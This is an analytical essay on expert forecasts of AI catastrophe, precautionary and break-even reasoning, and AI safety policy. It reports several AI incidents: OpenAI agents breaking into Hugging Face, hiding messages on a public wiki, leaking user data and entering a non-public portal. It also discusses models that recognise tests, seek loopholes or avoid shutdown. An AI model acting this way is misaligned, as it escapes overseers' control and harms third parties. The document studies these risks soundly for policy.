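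### Slow and rapid progress in the panel's forecasts

Wave 9 of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, held from 19 May to 10 June 2026, provides evidence that forecasters link the pace of AI to its danger. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the panel's estimates of the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. Panellists considered a slow scenario for progress up to 2030, in which AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks.

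| Catastrophe by | Median expert, slow progress | Median expert, rapid progress | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

Rapid progress could raise the risk in three ways. It makes a dangerous system more likely to arrive by 2100. It also gives such a system more years of the century in which to cause a catastrophe. Finally, it may make the system harder to contain, and only this third effect links Dana's dates to her containment odds.

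The panel's written reasons support that link. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because policymakers and society have less time to adapt. The numbers also support it, though less clearly. If the fivefold increase came only from a dangerous system being more likely to arrive, the chance of one arriving by 2100 after slow progress could be no more than 20%, even if arrival were certain after rapid progress. That seems low for a world in which AI is already a capable assistant in 2030 and researchers have another 70 years to improve it. But someone who thinks a system able to kill hundreds of millions is far beyond AGI might accept that figure.

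Even under rapid progress, only one of the ten percentage points of risk in the table falls before the end of 2030, and half of the risk comes after 2050. The median expert evidently does not expect a catastrophe as soon as very capable AI exists. Containment in these forecasts is therefore more a matter of preventing failure year after year than of passing a single test.

The experts seem to think that faster progress would increase the total risk almost entirely through AI. Under rapid progress, their median estimate for a catastrophe of this size from any cause by 2100 was 15%. The median expert attributed about 67% of the total risk to AI in that world, compared with roughly 30% under slow progress. These figures imply a non-AI risk of around 5% in both worlds, though a calculation from medians is only rough. Some panellists also doubted that one can separate the causes, since they expected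 AI to play a part in almost any future catastrophe.

Two other forecasts from the wave suggest that people could be less prepared if dangerous AI arrived early. Some panellists hoped that smaller disasters would lead governments to impose protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. The median expert gave a 62% chance that, by 2050, AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Assuming such an event happens, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it would come by 2031 and a 50% chance that it would come by 2035. Multiplying these medians gives about a 16% chance of such an event by 2031 and 31% by 2035. A dangerous system that arrived in the next few years would therefore probably come before a disaster of this size had warned governments to act.

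The timing of government action is also uncertain. The median expert gave a 25% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. On 12 June 2026, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. This did not count as restricting an initial release, because Anthropic had already released the models, but it shows that a government can act quickly once it is alarmed.

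### What conditional forecasts can't show

An estimate of the form "if progress is rapid, the risk is 10%" does not mean that speeding up AI would raise the risk to 10%. If most people in the street are carrying umbrellas, rain is more likely, but handing out umbrellas doesn't make it rain. A world with rapid progress by 2030 probably differs from a slow one in other ways too, such as how hard companies are racing and how much governments have intervened. A panellist who answers 10% is taking all of that into account. The panel's explanation is causal: speed leaves less time to adapt. But those other conditions may also account for some of the difference between 2% and 10%.

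The fivefold ratio also compares medians, so it does not show that a typical expert multiplied their own estimate by five.

People may not hold beliefs precise enough for such questions, either. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists and other groups to forecast economic growth, employment and inequality, both overall and assuming rapid AI progress, and to say how likely that progress was. These answers constrain one another. Someone who thinks rapid progress is fairly likely, and is very unsure of its effects, should also be unsure about the future overall. Between 11% and 21% of the economists, depending on the question, gave inconsistent answers, often because they seemed surer of the overall outcome than their other answers allowed. Karger and colleagues caution that fitting smooth curves to a few answers may have caused some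 of these inconsistencies.

People can also interpret the same scenario differently. Those in the economic study combined research, coding, creative work and robotics, so one person could picture "rapid progress" as mainly excellent robots and another as mainly excellent software. Karger and colleagues think this had a small effect, because people who departed from the scenario mostly did so in the same way, expecting faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics. The difference could matter more in forecasts of catastrophe, since an AI that can't act in the physical world needs human help to kill people on a large scale.

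### A pilot survey on faster AI research

In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey on what would happen if AI took over much of the work of AI research. The survey separated the pace of AI from its consequences. The organizers recruited ten superforecasters and eight people they called experts, who had experience in AI research or in forecasting AI.

In the first part, participants estimated the chance that, within some two-year period before 2029, AI would advance as much as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. The measure was "effective compute", which combines additional computing power with better algorithms. For example, doubling computing power and halving the amount that algorithms need increases effective compute fourfold. The median expert gave this threefold acceleration a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster gave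 it 8%.

Participants then imagined that AI had beaten human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. The experts' median rose only to 20.5%, while the superforecasters' rose to 18%. That result would bring the two groups almost into agreement, although their expectations differed. A high score on day-long research tasks would have little effect, since many participants already expected AI to achieve it by 2027. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the participating experts' estimate would rise above 50%, but some superforecasters would remain much more doubtful.

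For the second part, on consequences, METR chose four extreme events as signs that society had been transformed or destabilised, including a doubling or halving of the world's energy consumption in one year and disasters on the scale of COVID-19. The experts' median probability was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. A gap remained even when assuming a threefold or tenfold acceleration.

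Both groups raised their estimates by similar factors. But doubling an estimate of 18% adds 18 points, while doubling an estimate of 0.5% adds half a point. The groups can therefore treat pace as relevant to danger in much the same way and still end up further apart in percentage points. Dana and Emil, by contrast, agree about containment at each date, so learning the date would settle their dispute.

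Participants' reasons suggest that some of the remaining gap came from how they read the question. Experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived. Superforecasters were split on this, and also thought that physical limits and human intervention would prevent extreme effects. The medians could easily have been different, because there were only 18 participants and some of their estimates differed by several orders of magnitude. The experts were not typical of AI researchers, since only one had a doctorate in computer science. The extreme events are also a loose proxy for catastrophe; for example, energy use could double because AI had made everyone rich.

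### Tools and agents

These surveys asked people to link their answers. Severin Field instead looked at whether answers went together when respondents weren't asked to link them. The 111 experts in his 2025 survey rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). For four of the statements, the table shows the share of all respondents who agreed and the average rating in each professional group.

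| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

Field found that beliefs formed two clusters rather than varying independently. If the first three opinions were independent, only about six of the 111 people would hold all of them. People in the "controllable tool" cluster see AI as similar to other software and tend to agree with the last three statements in the table. People in the "uncontrollable agent" cluster compare future AIs to species rather than tools. They expect drives for self-preservation and control to emerge by themselves, and want researchers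 to take catastrophic risk seriously.

Field also found that people with the tool view tend to have shorter "timelines". In most of the debate this word refers to when someone expects AGI, but Field had asked when people wanted developers to build it. People who think AI is controllable therefore tended to want AGI sooner, but they also tended to think it is too distant to matter.

The clusters are looser than their names suggest. Field linked two beliefs if their correlation was at least 0.25, and at that level one belief accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. The sample is also too weak to support firm conclusions about the field. Few of the people he wrote to replied, and those with strong opinions about AI safety may have been more likely to reply. Most of the safety researchers, roughly ten people, came from one fellowship programme in Cambridge. People who think AI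 is dangerous and near are more likely to go into safety work, so including even a few safety researchers strengthens the correlations in the whole sample.

There are several explanations for the clusters, and they have different implications for the three questions.

One possible explanation for why people's answers to the three questions correlate is that they are responding sensibly to shared evidence. Someone who has spent years watching language models fail at simple tasks may conclude both that AGI is distant and that these systems are tools. If AI is a tool without goals, it has no reason to resist being switched off. And if AGI is decades away, engineers have longer to build a reliable off switch. Even people who reasoned perfectly would therefore give correlated answers.

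Field favours unfamiliarity as an explanation. Only 21% of respondents had good or fair knowledge of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on. Those who knew it were less likely to expect AIs to be tools without goals (29%, compared with 41% of the rest). The gap was larger for "scalable oversight", the study of how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors. Of those who knew the term well, 15% thought people could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others.

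But people read about dangers that interest them, so the concern may have come before the knowledge. The correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and the view that the risks are overstated was also weak, at −0.23, which leaves about 95% of the variation unexplained. In a small experiment, Field randomly gave people one of four short texts, including an explanation of the alignment problem by Stuart Russell and, as a baseline, a news article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. People became slightly more concerned, but the effects were too small to distinguish from chance. If people were unconcerned mainly because they lacked information, one might expect Russell's text to have had a larger effect. But a few minutes of reading is a weak test, and only 87 people reached the questions that followed.

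Another possible explanation is motivated reasoning, in which people believe what suits their work, their hopes or their friends. Field suggests that people may be defensive about their views. Respondents who wanted AGI soon rated the off-switch statement 3.4 on average, while those who never wanted it rated it 1.8. Enthusiasm may make people overrate the off switch, or trust in the off switch may make them enthusiastic, which would be reasonable. We can't tell which from a survey taken at one moment.

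In *What Are the Chances You're Right About Everything?*, the philosopher Joshi gives a reason for people in either cluster to worry about their own views. Political opinions in the United States tend to come in two packages, even on logically unrelated issues. To be justified in accepting a whole package, a loyal partisan must suppose that their own side is reliable on all of these issues and that the other side gets one unrelated issue after another wrong, which is hard to explain. The argument has less force here because the questions about AI are connected, but it would have more if people's answers were tied together more tightly than those connections justify. For instance, the claim that an AI takeover is decades away gives no direct reason to think that the AI involved will have no goals.

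### Separable for analysis

A person's answer to one of the three questions should often change their answer to another. People can still analyze the questions separately by estimating how likely containment is for each arrival date, without first deciding which date is right. Dana and Emil did this, which showed that their dispute was about timing.

Karger and colleagues did the same for the economic effects of AI. Economists disagreed widely about speed. A quarter of them gave rapid progress a probability of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. Yet this disagreement accounted for only 0.3% of the total variation in their forecasts of US growth to 2030, while disagreement about what would happen at a given speed accounted for 16.1%. The rest, about 84%, was each economist's own uncertainty. Karger and colleagues present these results as evidence against an earlier argument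 that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve.

Speed mattered so little partly because the economists did not expect it to change growth much. Their median growth forecast was 2.0% a year under slow progress and 3.3% under rapid progress. The panel's median forecast of catastrophe varies more with speed, by a factor of five, so disagreement about speed could explain more of the disagreement about catastrophe. The METR pilot suggests that people would still disagree mainly about the consequences, but it was much smaller, and nobody has published the same breakdown for catastrophe.

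Separating the three questions works less well for people whose answers all come from one general impression. Blake, the sceptic in the adversarial collaboration who expected the world to come through somehow, may be one of them. If asked for a q for 2030 and another for 2060, he would give two numbers, but he might not have based his total on them.

For everyone else, an interviewer could learn more by replacing the single question about P(doom) with several. The interviewer would describe one system in enough detail that everyone pictured the same abilities, then ask whether anyone could ever build it, how likely it is to arrive in each period, and how likely people are to contain it if it arrives then. Dana and Emil would give identical answers about containment but disagree about when the system will arrive.

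## Can a policy rest on possibility alone?

Governments have to decide what to do about AI before anyone can settle when a dangerous system will arrive or whether people could contain it. Some people argue that this doesn't matter, because it is enough that a catastrophe is possible. The claim that a policy can rest on possibility alone has at least three meanings:

- **Any chance:** any probability of catastrophe above zero justifies the policy, however small.
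- **Every view:** the policy is worth its cost on every reasonable view of timing and containment.
- **Trigger:** governments adopt the policy now, but it requires nothing of developers until a stated danger sign appears.

Someone who wants to ban advanced AI only because nobody can rule out extinction relies on the any-chance meaning. Better protection for hospital computers might be worthwhile whatever one's view of AI risk, since ordinary criminals attack them too. OpenAI's commitment to pause development if a model reached the "Critical" level for cyber risk was a trigger policy, although a company made it rather than a government.

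### The precautionary argument

The philosophical case for acting on a possibility comes mostly from environmental policy, where it is called the precautionary principle. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* sums up the idea as "better safe than sorry" and describes many attempts to make it precise. One of the most careful is the philosopher Stephen Gardiner's "core" principle. It uses a rule called maximin, which picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

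Maximin is a poor rule for most decisions. Suppose one option pays either 7 or 6, and another pays either 15 or 5. Maximin picks the first, even if there is a 99% chance that the second would pay 15. Gardiner therefore applies it only under certain conditions, which for AI give this argument:

1. Nobody can put reliable probabilities on the outcomes of advanced AI.
2. If developers go ahead, the outcome could be a catastrophe that nobody should accept.
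3. This catastrophe is a realistic threat, not merely a conceivable one.
4. Taking precautions would leave people with an acceptable outcome, and the benefits they would give up matter little by comparison.
5. So governments should take precautions.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein reaches a similar conclusion in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), arguing that regulators should guard especially carefully against the worst case if it would be a catastrophe. Premise 2 follows from the high value of π defended earlier. The other premises are harder to defend.

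#### Unknown probabilities

The forecasts seem to support premise 1. In the adversarial collaboration, the sceptics' final median was 0.12% and the concerned group's was 20%, and a figure that depends so much on who is asked is not reliable. But knowing that most informed estimates fall within a range is still useful. A very expensive precaution might be worth the money at 20% but not at 0.12%, and maximin does not take that difference into account. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* describes maximin as tempting when people can name the possible outcomes but not their probabilities, and warns that it has serious problems.

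In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), Yoshua Bengio says he trusts experts' estimates of extinction risk about as much as economists' long-term predictions. He doesn't think the estimates can determine policy alone, but he considers them an important signal.

People can also be cautious when they know something about the odds. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that aversion to risk supports the precautionary principle better than aversion to unknown probabilities does. Even when the odds are known, a risk-averse person may give extra weight to the worst outcomes while still considering the others.

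#### Tiny probabilities

For premise 3, Bengio answers people who think AGI is impossible, distant or harmless.

He says the objection that machines will never be conscious or have "true" intelligence is beside the point, and that a system could be dangerous without matching every human ability. If it equalled the best AI researchers, a company could run hundreds of thousands of copies of it to build something stronger.

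He responds to those who think AGI is decades away by pointing out that most AI researchers, himself included, had expected ChatGPT's abilities to arrive decades later than they did.

He answers people who expect AI to be kind by arguing that someone might deliberately give it the goal of preserving itself. People and countries make deals partly because neither side can be sure of defeating the other. A superintelligence might be sure of defeating us, and so have less reason to make a deal. Rules written in ordinary language may not restrain it either, because it may look for loopholes when a task is hard to complete within the rules, as a company's lawyers do.

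These replies show that the reassuring answers could be wrong, but not how likely that is. Because the stakes are so high, Bengio wants very strong evidence before anyone concludes that there is nothing to worry about. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that shifting the burden of proof in this way means requiring proof of safety up to some threshold, not absolute proof. Somebody then has to choose the threshold.

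A thought experiment called Pascal's mugging shows a problem with weighing tiny probabilities against huge losses. A stranger asks for your wallet and threatens to kill a trillion people by magic if you refuse. You are almost sure the threat is nonsense. But a one-in-a-billion chance of a trillion deaths averages out to 1,000 deaths, so if you simply multiply probabilities by losses, you should hand over the wallet. If you think the chance is smaller still, the stranger can threaten more people. Someone quoted by the Future of Life Institute had the same concern about AI, that with tiny odds "these large numbers might break the math".

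One response is to ignore all probabilities below some cut-off. People do this every day, since they could not otherwise cross a road. But the result depends on how one divides up the risk. A 1% risk spread evenly over a century is about 1 in 3.7 million per day. Someone who ignored anything below one in a million would ignore the risk every day, and so for the whole century. A cut-off therefore has to apply to the total risk that a decision affects.

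Critics compare concern about AI to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward justifies believing in God. Bengio replies that the risk is not tiny, since the median AI researcher put it at 5%. Even the sceptics' estimate of 0.12% is about 1 in 830, and few people would board a plane with those odds of crashing. Neither estimate is small enough for the comparison to hold.

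But this defence relies on a probability. If the 5% estimate is reliable enough to show that the risk isn't negligible, it is also reliable enough to use in weighing the risk against the cost of a precaution. Anyone who uses Bengio's reply has to weaken premise 1 and is no longer arguing from possibility alone.

#### Harm from delay

The main objection to premise 4 is that precautions can cause disasters too. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, rejects the strong form of the principle as "literally paralyzing", because every option carries some risk, including doing nothing. A ban on advanced AI might prevent extinction, but it might also leave humanity without a vaccine it needs in a terrible pandemic. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a rule that excludes any option with a non-zero chance of a sufficiently bad outcome. That rule would exclude both the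 ban and the decision not to impose it. The any-chance meaning fails for the same reason, since it justifies opposite policies.

Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, accepts that this is a real difficulty. He points out that requiring a minimum level of evidence doesn't remove it, since the harm from a precaution may meet that level as well. His own solution is proportionality, which has two parts:

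- **Consistency:** a version of the principle can't justify a precaution if the same version also advises against it.
- **Efficiency:** among the precautions that pass this test, governments should prefer the cheaper ones.

A rule that bans whatever might conceivably cause extinction fails the consistency test, because a ban might conceivably cause extinction too. A rule that requires scientific evidence of a route to disaster might pass, if the evidence that AI could be dangerous is better than the evidence that a delay would be dangerous. Even then, efficiency would rule out a ban if inspections were enough to prevent the disaster.

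The test also depends on what counts as a catastrophe. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* criticises Steel for saying that the effects of climate change are catastrophic and the cost of a carbon tax is not, without explaining how to compare harm to health with harm to the economy.

The same problem arises with AI. Bengio thinks it may be worth finding the cure for cancer "a bit later" in order to make AI safe. Cancer kills roughly ten million people a year, about 0.12% of everyone alive. Suppose AI would lead to a complete cure, and a one-year pause would delay it by a year. Counting only people alive today, the pause would have to lower the risk of extinction by about 0.12 percentage points to save as many lives as the delay would lose. That is the entire risk for a sceptic who puts it at 0.12%, but less than a hundredth of the risk for a forecaster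 who puts it at 20%.

This example's assumptions favour going ahead, because nobody knows whether AI will cure cancer, and extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the paralysis objection assumes acting and not acting are about equally risky, which is usually false. Possible harms on both sides are a reason to compare them.

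Steel also objects that Gardiner's argument is little help in hard cases, because almost any sensible rule would recommend a nearly free precaution that is certain to prevent a catastrophe. AI policies would cost something, and none is certain to work. Gardiner's conditions thus support cheap precautions, which make sense on every view, but they don't settle how much cost a government should accept.

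### The break-even rule

To answer that, one has to compare the cost of a policy with its expected benefit, which is the risk, times the share of the risk that the policy removes, times the loss from a catastrophe. A policy is worthwhile when:

**risk > cost ÷ (share of risk removed × loss)**

Suppose, for illustration, that the loss is $100 trillion, a little less than a year of world output. The table compares a small policy measure with a large one.

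| | Small measure | Large measure |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $1 billion | $1 trillion |
| Share of risk removed | 2% | 30% |
| Break-even risk | 0.05% | about 3.3% |
| Expected benefit if the risk is 0.12% | $2.4 billion | $36 billion |
| Expected benefit if the risk is 20% | $400 billion | $6 trillion |

The sceptic and the worried forecaster should both support the small measure, but only the worried forecaster should support the large one. The rule also shows the problem with taking "possible" to mean any chance at all. If the risk were one in a trillion, removing all of it would be worth only $100. A tiny chance can justify a large expense only if the loss is far greater or infinite. But if the loss is infinite, every policy that lowers the risk at all has infinite value, so the rule gives no way to choose between a good policy and a bad one.

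The every-view meaning is still tenable, but it requires more than possibility. The small measure meets it only if every reasonable estimate of the risk is above 0.05%. Yann LeCun's estimate of "effectively zero" is presumably lower, so a supporter has to explain why his view is unreasonable or find a measure he would also accept.

Side benefits can lower the risk of catastrophe needed to justify a measure. If the small measure also prevented $800 million of ordinary cybercrime, its net cost would be $200 million and the break-even risk would fall to 0.01%. If it prevented $1 billion, it would pay for itself even if a catastrophe were impossible. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Chisholm and Clarke recommend such "dual purpose" policies for climate change.

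Chisholm and Clarke also favour minimax regret, a rule for choosing the option whose greatest possible regret is smallest. The rule is attractive for AI because it needs no probabilities, but it can justify spending far too much. If a measure were certain to prevent a possible $100 trillion loss, following the rule would mean paying up to $50 trillion for it, even if the chance of the loss were one in a trillion.

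The size of the loss matters as much as the size of the risk. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, notes that US policymakers value a life at about $10 million. At that value, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion, so the large measure would break even at about 0.1% and the sceptic would narrowly support it. Giving extra weight to the worst outcomes would also lower the break-even point. Two people can therefore agree on π, F(H) and q and still disagree about whether a policy is worth its cost.

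Jones starts with the COVID-19 pandemic, in which the United States gave up about 4% of a year's output to limit a disease with a mortality rate of roughly 0.3%. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the average American produces in a year. Jones then builds a model in which AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction at the end of a decade. Spending could remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's output would remove a quarter of it. In this model, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of output every year, even if the welfare of future generations is given no value.

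But when Jones ran the model ten million times with different assumptions, the best amount to spend was zero in 33% of the runs. He gives a rough test for when this happens:

**effectiveness of spending × willingness to pay < 1**

Effectiveness is the share of the removable risk that a year's output would eliminate, times the number of years of spending, which in the main case is 0.5 × 10, or 5. Willingness to pay is the value of the lives that spending could save, measured in years of output, which in the main case is 0.6. Spending is worthwhile if the product of the two exceeds 1, and here it is 3. If the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, the product would be 0.3, and the best policy would be to spend nothing. The break-even risk is about 0.33%, so by this test a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.12% would spend nothing. The comparison is imperfect because the sceptic's estimate covers the rest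 of the century and Jones's covers a decade.

The same sceptic, using the same value of a life, narrowly supported the large measure above. The difference comes from how much risk the money removes. In the table, $1 trillion removes 30% of the risk, while in Jones's main case about $29 trillion (a year of American output) removes only 25%. Nobody has good evidence about which is closer to the truth.

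### How timing and containability enter

How much of the risk money can remove depends on how well developers can contain AI. In Jones's results, the best amount to spend would fall from 15.8% of output to 5.9% if money could remove only a fifth of the risk instead of half. If it could remove only a tenth, the best amount by his test would be zero.

People with opposite views about containment can both reject a policy of more monitoring. Someone who thinks developers will succeed without it considers the risk low, so the extra monitoring hardly seems worth paying for. Someone who thinks nobody can control a superintelligence may put the risk near 100% but also think that monitoring would not reduce it. The second person might still support a ban, because a ban would stop the system from being built.

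Timing affects the rule through discounting, the practice of giving later losses less weight. At 3% a year, a $100 trillion loss 50 years from now counts as about $23 trillion today. This raises the small measure's break-even risk from 0.05% to 0.22%, so a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.12% and expects any catastrophe to be that far off would no longer support the measure. The large measure's break-even risk rises to about 15%, still below the worried forecaster's 20%. At a discount rate of 1%, roughly the rate Jones uses, the small measure's break-even risk is only 0.08%, and the sceptic would still support it. Whether timing changes the verdict on a policy can therefore depend on the discount rate.

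A later danger can justify more total spending, even if it justifies less each year. In Jones's model, the best policy is to spend 16.9% of output a year if the danger is five years away and 10.2% if it is 20 years away. The total is about 0.85 years of output for the earlier danger and about two years of output for the later one.

If a catastrophe is far off, officials can also wait for better information. Suppose an official puts the risk at 5%. The large measure would cost $1 trillion and bring an expected benefit of $1.5 trillion, so it passes the break-even rule with a net gain of $0.5 trillion. But suppose further research has a 25% chance of raising the estimate to 17% and a 75% chance of lowering it to 1%. An official who waits can buy the measure only if the estimate rises, when the net gain would be $4.1 trillion. With a 25% chance of that outcome, the expected net gain from waiting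 is about $1 trillion, twice the gain from acting now.

Waiting works only if the warning comes while the measure can still help. If there were a 51% chance of the warning coming too late, the official would do equally well by acting now or waiting. If the chance were higher, acting now would be better.

### Should regulation wait for evidence?

The policy analyst Dean Ball argued for waiting when he opposed California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on the safety of advanced AI. *What Are the Real Questions in AI?* quotes him objecting that the bill set a precedent of regulating new technologies on the basis of "almost entirely speculative risks". He expected many promising technologies in the coming decade and did not want governments to treat them all this way. Supporters had told him that waiting for empirical evidence would make regulation "too late", but he had never heard a persuasive argument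 for that.

The writer Scott Alexander took the opposite view when asked about the motivation for an AI safety bill. He wrote that one objection sounded like asking why anyone needs nuclear safety when no plant has ever melted down. The comparison fairly answers the claim that a harm must happen before governments can act, but it is less helpful in deciding what the rules should be. Nuclear engineers understood how a reactor could fail before they built power stations, while nobody has a comparable theory of how an advanced AI would fail. Rules written too early might make developers spend money on the wrong precautions.

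According to *What Are the Real Questions in AI?*, Ball's position assumes that clear evidence of danger will appear well before a catastrophe becomes possible. That depends on whether AI research speeds up suddenly once AI does most of it, whether failed attempts at serious harm will serve as warnings, and how well people can forecast new abilities.

The evidence since then is mixed. The incidents of 2026 gave people visible warnings while the systems were still too weak to cause a catastrophe, as Ball would expect. But forecasts from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel implied that a smaller AI disaster, the kind that might alarm governments, will probably not happen by 2031. AI is also improving quickly compared with lawmaking. If METR's measure of AI ability keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will double more than six times before a law that takes two years to pass comes into force.

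Ball later made a different argument for relying on developers. In a debate with Max Tegmark, which Shapira published as *Max Tegmark vs Dean Ball*, Ball said he suspected that no leading company would release a model that seemed likely to pose a risk of overthrowing the US government. That may be true, but a company has to notice the danger first, and models can do harm during testing, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face.

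A trigger policy is a compromise between acting now and waiting. When regulators don't know how large or likely an irreversible harm is, Sunstein recommends that they buy an "option" to prevent it later. For AI, that might mean paying for monitoring, passing the necessary laws in advance and making sure developers can stop quickly. In the official's example, suppose these preparations cost $10 billion and reduce the chance of a late warning from 60% to 20%. They would be worth about $410 billion, because the large measure would be much more likely to still be useful when the official wanted it.

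The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a general form for precautionary rules, drawn from Alan Randall's work on risk: if there is evidence stronger than E that an activity poses a threat more serious than T, governments should use a remedy stronger than R. The difficulty is deciding where to set E, T and R. If E is too low, false alarms will interrupt harmless work, and if it is too high, the alarm may come after the harm. Randall would accept weaker evidence when the remedy is likely to produce more evidence, as a temporary halt for inspection might.

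The trigger meaning therefore holds too, but only for people who expect that the sign will appear in time, that someone will notice it, and that the remedy will still work. They don't need to agree on a date for dangerous AI or on a value of q. But Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have reason to doubt that the sign would come in time, because they fear a system that behaves well until nobody can stop it.

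The adversarial collaboration shows how a trigger could appeal to both camps. One possible trigger is a finding by evaluators that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The median sceptic gave such a finding a 1% chance by 2030, and the median concerned participant gave it 25%. If it set off the $1 trillion measure, the sceptic would put the expected cost at only $10 billion.

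Even so, the median sceptic and the median concerned participant would disagree once the alarm had sounded. The sceptic would put the risk at 1%, below the 3.3% at which the large measure breaks even, while the concerned participant would put it at 25%. With a loss of $100 trillion, a measure that removed 30% of the risk would be worthwhile to the sceptic only if it cost less than $300 billion.

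## Which policies need which premises

Governments and companies have adopted or proposed six main kinds of policy, listed here roughly from least to most burdensome: disclosure, public testing, defences against many threats, commitments triggered by measured capabilities, power to block a release, and a pause or ban. To support triggered commitments, people have to agree on a warning sign but not on a date. By the break-even rule, the more burdensome policies need a larger risk to justify them. Those policies may also require a particular answer about timing or containment, which lawmakers sometimes write into a bill.

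### Disclosure, incident reports and whistleblowers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them, and may not punish employees who report dangers. The state's attorney general can seek $1 million per violation, according to TensorFeed. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties with a 72-hour reporting deadline. It takes effect in January 2027.

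Supporters of these laws need to believe only that AI could do serious harm, that developers may learn of a danger before anyone else does, and that somebody outside the company could do something useful with the information. The last of these is the only premise about containment. The case for the laws hardly depends on when dangerous AI could arrive. Someone who compares AI with jet aircraft, as LeCun does, can support them because the aviation industry also reports its accidents.

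Outsiders might not have learned of some of the 2026 incidents if OpenAI had not disclosed them. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* reports that, after the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI also admitted that its agents had used a German wiki as a secret message board, leaked images belonging to 53 ChatGPT users and entered a non-public Australian government health portal.

The best objection is that a reporting law covers only incidents that developers notice and that meet the law's definition. Anthropic did not find one of its January incidents until August, and a 15-day deadline that starts at discovery would not have led to an earlier report. SB 53, as enacted, counts loss of control over a model only if somebody dies or is injured. Another clause covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke it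 and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An agent that escapes and hurts nobody may therefore not count.

The European Commission reads the EU's AI Act more broadly. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the Commission's guidelines on serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, although the guidelines don't bind companies or courts. California's definition suits someone who expects AI to injure a few people before it can kill many. Yudkowsky and Soares expect no second try after a superintelligence's first serious failure, so for them the only reports that matter are those of near misses.

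### Public capacity to test models

A government with its own testers depends less on what developers choose to tell it. *White House's Anthropic move jolts Congress back into the AI debate* (2026) reports that President Trump signed an order in spring 2026 asking companies to submit advanced models to the government 30 days before release. Companies can decline. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have proposed a permanent evaluation programme in the Department of Energy. Hawley called the programme "pretty modest" in Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* (2026).

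Testing appeals most to people who are unsure whether AI is dangerous. LawAI, a legal research institute, uses the term "radical optionality" for policies that keep choices open while nobody knows how AI will develop, and employing trained testers is one such policy. People who are already certain that AI is safe, or that it will end in catastrophe, would learn little from the results, though they might hope to persuade others with them. Timing matters more for testing than for disclosure, because a government needs years to hire and train testers. If a catastrophe could come soon, testing is more urgent, but the testers are less likely to be ready in time.

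The policy also assumes that tests can reveal danger. Suppose officials think there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and their test flags 80% of dangerous models and 5% of safe ones. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 2%. But if dangerous models usually recognise the test and behave well, the test might flag only 20% of them. A pass would then lower the chance only to about 9%, and officials who treated it as proof of safety might be worse off than if they had run no test. This concern is real, since Anthropic itself says that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

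Testing shortly before release can also come too late. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still under evaluation.

### Defences useful against many threats

Hospitals can patch their software, banks can keep backups offline, and governments can store protective equipment. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer has asked for part of a dangerous virus. In 2024 the US government issued a framework that would require federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders. A presidential order on AI had called for the framework, but screening also stops people who have never used AI. In May 2025 President Trump told officials to revise or replace the framework.

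This is the only kind of policy that a person can support while thinking an AI catastrophe is impossible, because the threat from criminals and natural pandemics already justifies some of the spending. People who expect dangerous AI will value better defences differently depending on whom they trust. The two people described earlier both put q at 0.8, but one trusts mainly developers (d = 0.75, s = 0.2) and the other mainly society (d = 0.2, s = 0.75). If better defences raise s by 0.1 for both, the chance of a containment failure falls from 20% to 17.5% for the first person and to 12% for the second.

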